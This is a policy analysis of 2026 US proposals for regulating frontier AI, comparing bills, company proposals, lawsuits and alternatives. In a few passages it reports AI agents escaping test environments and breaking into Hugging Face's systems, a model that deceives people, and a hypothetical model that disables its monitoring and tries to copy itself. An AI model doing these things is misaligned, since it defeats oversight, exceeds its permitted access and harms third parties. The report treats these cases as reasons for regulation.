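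People can support regulation without trusting the regulator. In a 2024 Pew survey, 62% of adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

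## What new AI agencies have been proposed, and how would they work?

Americans want stricter AI rules but doubt that the government can enforce them well. Three bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ mainly over who tests the models and whether a company needs permission to release one. Lawmakers proposed many of the current bills after an OpenAI agent that was being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, as WLRN reported.

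None of the three proposals would create an independent commission. Since the *Slaughter* decision, a commission would offer little extra protection from the president. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, so it would both encourage the AI industry and police it, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear power.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that also covered research funding and school curricula. They split up the draft because up to eight committees would have had to consider it as a single bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

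A company's duties grow with its size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets thresholds based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
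| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment |

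The thresholds count spending by affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid them by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. The bill requires officials to consider more efficient training methods, which could let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing, but it allows them only to raise the thresholds, not lower them.

Loss of control over a model counts as a serious incident even if nobody gets hurt, whereas California's SB 53 counts it only if it causes death or injury.

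The regulator would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary. This official would write rules, receive incident reports and license the assessors. The June draft would have established CAISI, the government's existing team of testers, in law, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Trahan's office. The July bill does not mention CAISI, so the new regulator might have to borrow CAISI's experts or compete with it for staff.

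### Private assessors with a public licence

An independent verification organization is a private assessor, licensed by government, that checks an AI developer's safety work. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan. It could then demand the developer's unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. Its work would also cover models the developer used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 30 days to publish the report, after removing trade secrets and security details.

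The assessor must judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A chatbot that encouraged many separate suicides would probably fall outside this definition.

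FDA reviewers have clinical trials to work from, but the assessors would not, and the FRONTIER Act does not specify how much economic benefit would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Each company would choose and hire its own assessor, the arrangement that encouraged false reports in Gujarat. The bill has some protections against false reports. The regulator must revoke an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had recommended a suitable remedy and the company ignored it. Officials can also order another assessment at any time to see whether it gives the same result. A company may not make its annual auditor's pay depend on the findings, but the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verification organizations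 to the regulator.

Courts would put little additional pressure on licensed assessors. People injured by a model could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, assessors might turn down the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But it also means a merely careless assessor would risk little except losing its licence.

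Supporters think private assessors would develop better tests than officials could. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. Licensing would attract money and talent to a field that now depends on small groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted verification organizations, praises the bill for letting competing assessors improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. These are good reasons to use outside testers, but not to let the company choose them. The regulator could license the same groups and assign one to each company.

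### What happens if a company ignores its assessor

After an ordinary assessment, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about any faults. The assessor then has seven days to say whether this is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company must send the regulator a summary of the findings that includes the assessor's opinion.

The bill lets the government punish a company for refusing access, missing a report, misleading officials or breaking its own safety framework, but not for leaving a fault unfixed or rejecting the assessor's advice. Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill enthusiastically, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

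If a catastrophe is imminent, the commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary must first warn the company and let it fix the problem, unless there is no time. A provisional order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, where the government must justify the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with new findings.

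This procedure is much clearer than the one the government used to shut down Fable 5 in June. The secretary would have to publish final orders and tell Congress about every order within three days. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could try to avoid these rules by citing another reason, such as a smaller risk or an ordinary export concern.

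The limits on court review are more worrying. Until the secretary issues a final order, judges could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional, so a president who wanted to punish a critic could do a lot of damage in 45 days. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and a similar provisional order could begin and end before any judge considered whether the government had treated the company fairly.

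Companies could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting or assessment rules, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford even the larger fine for a while. Its managers would probably worry more about prison, since anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order would face up to ten years. State attorneys general could request the reports and sue over some violations, which would help if federal officials were reluctant to act.

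The emergency powers would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The largest would have to hire a verification organization within a year after the regulator licensed the first one with room for clients. The regulator would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules, so these companies might go 18 months or more without a licensed assessor.

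### State laws and the November revision

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt (override) so much state law.

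Technology companies want a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions and covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a few safety laws for the largest developers.

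On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a revised bill under which federal rules would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not endorsed the changes, so Trahan risks losing him as a co-author.

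The revision matters most in California, which is building its own system. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. On 18 November he also proposed state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to limit AI systems that design their successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, and Alondra Nelson.

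The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of California's testing and reporting system, though perhaps not the shutdown power, because it is outside the three areas. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its frontier law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Other governments could learn from California's mistakes only if Congress let the state go ahead.

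### The SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

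Since companies would not choose the evaluators, no evaluator could win business by being lenient. But officials who worked inside a company every day would be at high risk of regulatory capture. The government would also need many more experts than CAISI can now afford.

The bill would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities or the resources they put into development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They consider this the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. A limit on every American developer would remove much of the disadvantage a company faces if it slows down alone, though it would not bind companies in China. Officials would need a reliable way to measure capability, or companies could train models to score just below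 the limit.

Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an escaped agent attacked a business's computers, the business might no longer have to persuade a judge that the developer owed it a duty of care. This liability might not help the Tumbler Ridge families, who allege that OpenAI failed to report a dangerous user.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, proposes civil penalties but gives no amounts. It describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. It refers to frontier models but doesn't specify how large a developer must be before the rules apply.

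The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the current pace of releases, several more models could appear before the government's evaluators started work.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act, and the MONITOR Act would not override stronger state laws.

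Schiff bases his argument for the bill on companies' incentives. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he said in October that there was "too much profit motive" for companies to police themselves and that a company that put safety first could fall behind. He had also praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Requiring approval would address the incentive he describes, because a company that submitted poor evidence would lose sales.

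Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The bill could improve on that approach if it required published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal, none of which the government's secret framework clearly provides. But requiring a licence would also delay safe models. And an administration that disliked a company could hold back its model by doing nothing, which is harder to challenge in court than an order.

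The bill's effect will depend heavily on details that Hashim and colleagues do not give, including which developers it covers, when it comes into force, how quickly officials must decide, and what a company must pay if it releases a model without approval.

### One faulty model under three laws

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. In 2 of 100 tests, the model switched off its monitoring software and tried to copy itself to another computer. The company believes a new filter will prevent this, and it wants its own engineers to start using the model in the meantime.

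Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would first decide whether the fault invalidated its last report. If so, it would have seven days to tell the regulator and the company. The company would have seven days to reply, and the assessor would then have seven more to judge the reply. The launch date would have arrived by then. The procedure would not stop the company from releasing the model, or its engineers from using it in the meantime.

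If the assessor believed a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. But two failures in 100 tests might not prove an imminent threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. Customers would at least learn about the risk, because the company would have to publish its assessment when it released the model.

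Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could find the fault before the engineers began using the model. If the safety standards required monitoring that a model could not switch off, the company would have to fix the fault before that use began. But the standards might not cover the fault if nobody had anticipated such behaviour when officials wrote them. During the first 18 months, the government would have to rely mainly on emergency orders.

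Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval for the launch. A bad report from the verification organization would probably delay it, even if nobody could show that a catastrophe was imminent, so the company would have good reason to pay for tests proving that its filter worked. Hashim and colleagues describe the licence only as a condition of release, so it is unclear whether the company's engineers would also need one to use the model internally in the meantime.

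When officials are unsure about a model, the FRONTIER Act would let it go on sale, while the MONITOR Act would keep it off the market. The SAFE AI Act would let officials require a particular standard in advance, but they would have the difficult job of writing it.

### The National AI Charter Act

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, wants to regulate how AI companies are owned and run. In October she released the National AI Charter Act, a framework for a bill she has not yet introduced. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter (its permission to operate), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies, check compliance and manage federal testing. Companies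 would need new approval every ten years.

Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Executives would certify every quarter that the company was safe and obeying the rules, and could face perjury charges if they lied. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

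These changes would bring people with different interests into decisions that managers and investors now make. But a public-interest director could lose every vote and might be unable to tell the public what had happened. Managers would have more to fear from the perjury rule, which would make hiding a known fault personally risky.

Jayapal would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. AI companies could not take part in search or social media, or own banks, retailers or drug companies. Interlocking boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundles would be illegal. Google would have to restructure, because it builds Gemini, sells cloud computing and runs a search engine. These rules would give suppliers less financial interest in an AI company growing quickly, but they could also create more competitors and speed up the race to develop AI.

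The framework does not define "AI company" or explain how the restrictions would apply to different corporate structures. A bank that trained a model to detect fraud might need a charter, and might then have to choose between the model and its banking business. It is also unclear whether Google's AI division or its whole parent company would need a charter.

Requiring Congress to approve individual companies would be risky. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States after a bitter political fight, and the bank lost its federal status four years later. AI companies facing a similar vote would have a strong reason to please whichever party was in power and to spend even more on elections.

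### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, propose a smaller change. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

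The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model, with no revenue from the previous year, might not be covered unless the department treated it as a version of an older system. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, so it would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it.

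### Anthropic's draft and its later proposals

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

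Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. But the two bills set almost the same threshold for blocking a model, and the FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure exclusive. The bills differ more clearly on evaluators, who would only have to register with the Commerce Department under Anthropic's draft but would need a licence that officials can revoke under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft contained policies the company had promoted openly since June.

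On 30 November Dario Amodei outlined stronger rules that would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to admit the kind of outside evaluators he had proposed in September. The government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The delay would reduce the advantage a company gains by using each model to build the next one quickly.

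Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders propose to outlaw "superintelligence" permanently, including systems that match human cognitive abilities. Such a ban would be simpler than continuous supervision, but regulators would still have to test models to decide which ones it covered.

### The White House plan and Britain's promise

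In July Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent watchdog, modelled on FINRA, that would vet AI models with the industry's help, according to Lau and colleagues. The White House Accord, signed two months later, lacks FINRA's compulsory membership and government supervisor. A FINRA-style body would need both, which would probably require an act of Congress.

In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim. Parliament has not yet passed such a law. The government's planned amendment on incident reporting is narrower and would not let the AI Security Institute demand access to a model or stop its release.

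### Prospects in the new Congress

Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to their 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome opposition in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans there. To override a veto by President Trump if every member voted, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and, based on the current count of seats, 31 in the House.

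Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight despite support from some Republicans. Republicans Maloy and Moran have sponsored bills with Democrats, and Moran helps lead a new House caucus on AI safety. Disputes over committee work could also cause delays. Some incoming House leaders oppose a special AI committee because it would take work from their own committees.

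The Senate has several competing plans. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, who could return as head of the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed federal safety standards and independent audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

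Disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of becoming law. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, told Broadband Breakfast in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported them. The White House Accord also calls for outside audits and allows for its measures to become law later, so Trump would find it easier to accept them than a licensing system.

Many safety groups want a law that goes further. In a joint letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and the right of states to set stricter rules. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three demands. The revised FRONTIER Act would meet the demands on audits and states' rights, but Hashim and colleagues note that it has no binding federal safety standards.

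### Which incentives would the proposals change?

The three Commerce Department bills focus on dangerous models and would do little about a chatbot that flatters users or steers them towards an advertiser's products. Jayapal's framework deals more directly with ownership and business interests, but its vague definitions make its effects hard to predict. The White House plan is not detailed enough to compare with the others.

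In the table, a dash means that neither the bill nor the published descriptions of it mention a measure of that kind.

| Proposal | Profit from early release | Harm to outsiders | Race between rivals | Assessors' wish to please clients | Ownership and other businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, with November revision | Published assessments; orders only in an emergency | Fines, but no new liability for developers | Audits when AI helps build new models | Assessors can lose their licences | Disclosure of major owners |
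| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government standards | Liability for models' unintended actions | Limits on the pace of development | Government does the testing | — |
| MONITOR Act | Government must approve release | — | Same approval rule for competitors | — | — |
| National AI Charter Act | Approval for high-risk systems | Legal duty to prevent public harm | — | Government testing facilities | Separation from infrastructure, search and social media |
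| AI Kill Switch Act | — | Shutdown orders after an incident | Slowdown orders after an incident | — | — |
| Anthropic's October draft | Orders only in an emergency | — | — | Pay cannot depend on results | — |

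## Is a new agency better than the alternatives?

Most of the bills before Congress would create a new AI regulator. But governments could also strengthen existing regulators, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or require them to publish what they know about their models. A new agency is worth its cost only if it would prevent rare catastrophes or everyday harm better than these alternatives would, and could cope with fast technical change and a shortage of experts.

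### Existing regulators

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) that AI should be left to existing regulators. It points out that the United States already has 15 cabinet agencies and 50 independent commissions, and that those responsible for cars, medicines and consumer products can already take unsafe products off the market. The technical knowledge behind AI is much the same everywhere, but judging its risks in transport takes different knowledge from judging them in policing or music. A single agency covering all uses of AI would therefore need to understand every industry, and R Street fears it would become a "shadow legislator".

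R Street is right that existing regulators are better placed to handle most everyday harm from AI. A banking regulator, for example, will understand a biased lending program better than a new AI agency would. But the attack on Hugging Face involved no car, medicine or loan, and it happened because of how OpenAI trained and contained its models. R Street's argument refutes the case for an agency covering all uses of AI, but it is much weaker against an agency that supervises only the few companies training the most capable models.

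The FTC's response to the attack shows the powers and limits of an existing regulator. In October 2026, about three months after the attack, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, and the FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. These investigative powers are strong, but to punish either company the FTC would normally have to show an unfair or deceptive practice, and careless containment of an experimental model may not qualify.

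Congress could fill such gaps by giving an existing body new duties. SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security, compares this with a standalone agency in *Options for an AI Governance Entity*. An office inside an existing department would cost less and could use the department's legal powers, but the department's older mission might narrow its view. A standalone agency could deal with problems that fall between departments, but it would take longer to set up and might struggle to recruit. The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would combine the two approaches by putting a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. Officials' power to examine and stop a model matters more than whether they work in a department or a standalone agency.

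### Liability and insurance

Liability already applies to AI. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* reports that IBM's Christina Montgomery noted at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that companies must take reasonable care to avoid injuring people, and that a lender is liable for discrimination whether a person or a program made the decision. Liability also works well when technology changes fast, because a court can ask whether a company was careful given what it knew at the time, without a new rule for each model.

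Liability law works badly for disasters that cost more than a company can pay. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, but Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the bill, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives each owner a reason to care how the others behave. AI developers could form a similar pool, but it would have perhaps six members, while the nuclear pool covers more than 90 reactors.

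The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, which the company could never pay for. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. The company would bear that cost, on average, if courts charged it $10 billion whenever the small accident happened.

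Punitive damages for smaller accidents would penalize companies for risking a catastrophe before one happens, which ordinary damages don't do. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages, which would rule out a $10 billion penalty for an accident that did $10 million of harm.

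### What courts can do without an agency

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze the development of advanced AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, Athrappully reports. The order would also stop AI systems from researching more capable ones by themselves, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

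The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek orders against unlawful business practices. They name five such practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

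A suit like this has advantages. The nonprofits did not have to wait for Congress, and they can use executives' warnings as evidence, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. If the case goes ahead, the court can compel the companies to hand over internal documents.

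The nonprofits must first show that they may sue over a disaster that has not happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about this in September. California's law requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023 California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, so courts may accept this one too. OpenAI could also argue that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, as it did when a Hawaii resident sued in 2025 to halt ChatGPT in his state, according to Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

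A judge who wanted to grant the freeze would then have to decide which models count as "more capable". GPT-6.1, the model that OpenAI cancelled, wrote better than its predecessor but deceived people more often, and a court has no laboratory to measure such differences. The judge could appoint an expert to monitor the companies, as American judges have done with prisons, but that expert would in effect be a small AI regulator without a budget or a mandate from the legislature.

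Florida's case against OpenAI raises the same difficulty. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court to stop the company from developing models without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). No law designates anyone to give that approval. An order might also have no force outside Florida, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion, after an agent got out of its test environment and reached a public chatbot, so the motion did not cause the pause.

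Separate lawsuits can also conflict. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can align them with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Another lawsuit accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX of illegally agreeing to slow down, Bot Mutiny reports. One court could order the companies to stop while another punished them for stopping together. Courts can halt a particular practice and order compensation for its victims, but they are poorly placed to set the pace of a whole industry.

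### Disclosure alone

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers disclosure to government vetting. In June 2026 it reviewed the draft that later became the FRONTIER Act and liked its requirement that companies publish their safety plans and have licensed private auditors check them. Companies could still take risks, but they would have to write down what they expected to happen. After an accident, officials could compare this record with what happened and decide whether the company had been negligent.

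Cato also welcomed the draft's plan to write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year, and worried that most of the scheme would expire after three years. So even this critic accepts a permanent body of government experts, and objects mainly to letting officials decide which models may be released.

R Street expects less from disclosure. It argues that nutrition labels have had little effect on what people buy, that developers often cannot explain their models' decisions, and that an AI audit depends on how the auditor ranks privacy, safety and accuracy. Evidence from other industries is more encouraging where a clear standard exists. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found in 2008 that when larger water utilities in Massachusetts had to mail customers a yearly report, their violations of drinking-water rules fell by 30% to 44%. Few customers could change supplier, so the utilities were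 probably responding to embarrassment or political pressure. But those reports compared the water with legal limits, and AI models have almost no such limits. Disclosure also lets the company decide whether to release a dangerous model.

| Option | Rare catastrophe | Everyday harm | Fast change | Scarce expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger existing regulators | Gaps where no sector is involved | Officials know the industry and its customers | Old laws may not fit new systems | Each regulator needs its own AI experts |
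| Liability and insurance | Damages may exceed what anyone can pay | Victims can win compensation, but slowly | Courts adapt case by case | Judges and insurers depend on outside experts |
| Disclosure alone | Gives a warning but no power to act on it | Works best with a clear standard | Companies can update reports quickly | Needs few officials, but someone must check the reports |
| New agency for frontier developers | Can act before release or during training | Adds little to existing law | Depends on flexible rules and quick reviews | Gathers experts in one place, if it can hire them |

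A new agency is most clearly better than the alternatives at preventing catastrophes. The case for one is weaker for everyday harm, because existing regulators and courts can deal with much of it if they have enough staff and clear laws.

### Would licensing slow useful products?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that people die when licensing delays useful technology. It says that regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has nearly destroyed nuclear power, and that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to reach patients because of the FDA. R Street adds that AI companies update their systems weekly or even daily, so requiring formal approval of every change would slow them down, give opponents of AI several chances to block progress, and perhaps drive developers abroad.

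Most of the wait for a new drug comes before the FDA's review. An AI agency could limit its reviews to the most capable models and let companies make small updates without review. But even a short review has a cost. If a new model would bring its users $10 billion of extra benefits a year, a 60-day delay would cost them about $1.6 billion. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

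The main disagreement is whether a review could achieve that. Someone who thinks such accidents are extremely unlikely, or that officials would not spot the danger, should reject licensing even for the largest models, while someone who shares Amodei's fears should accept the delay. The argument about speed therefore rules out requiring a licence for every AI product, but it does not settle whether to require one for the few most capable models.

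### Would compliance costs protect large companies?

R Street warns that established companies would help write the first rules and gain from anything that raised their rivals' costs. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who favoured licensing, warned of the same danger at the 2023 hearing. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

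Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in 2018, provides some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after the law took effect. The websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but they lasted among advertising suppliers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

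Unlike the GDPR, which applies to businesses of almost every size, the FRONTIER Act would spare most start-ups its yearly audits. This answers most of the objection, but makers of open models might still suffer. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be hard for them to meet, because they cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the safety gain was worth losing some of the largest companies' main competitors.

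### Why do AI companies ask for regulation?

At the 2023 hearing, Sam Altman's "number one" recommendation was a new agency to license powerful AI, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. He proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of ability, with internal and external tests before release (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Two years later, with Republicans in power, he told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

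OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a position between the two. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had the staff to do this well. CAISI could only recommend changes; the company would make the final decision and then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also need yearly outside audits, and Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

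Altman had therefore moved from proposing a licence to proposing only a compulsory outside evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that under this plan the evaluation would constrain companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. It also worries that Congress would override the state laws before the federal system worked. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

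Public Citizen accuses the companies of fighting regulation "tooth and nail" and then asking for help with dangers they created. The evaluations in OpenAI's plan would apply mainly to OpenAI and its closest rivals, so the plan does not fit the simplest suspicion, that OpenAI wants to crush start-ups with paperwork. Other parts of the plan would help its business. A single federal law would spare it stricter state laws, tighter export controls on chips would hold back Chinese competitors, and a ban on unevaluated models in federal agencies would help companies whose models had already passed. Each measure also has a plausible safety purpose, so readers cannot infer OpenAI's motive from the plan alone.

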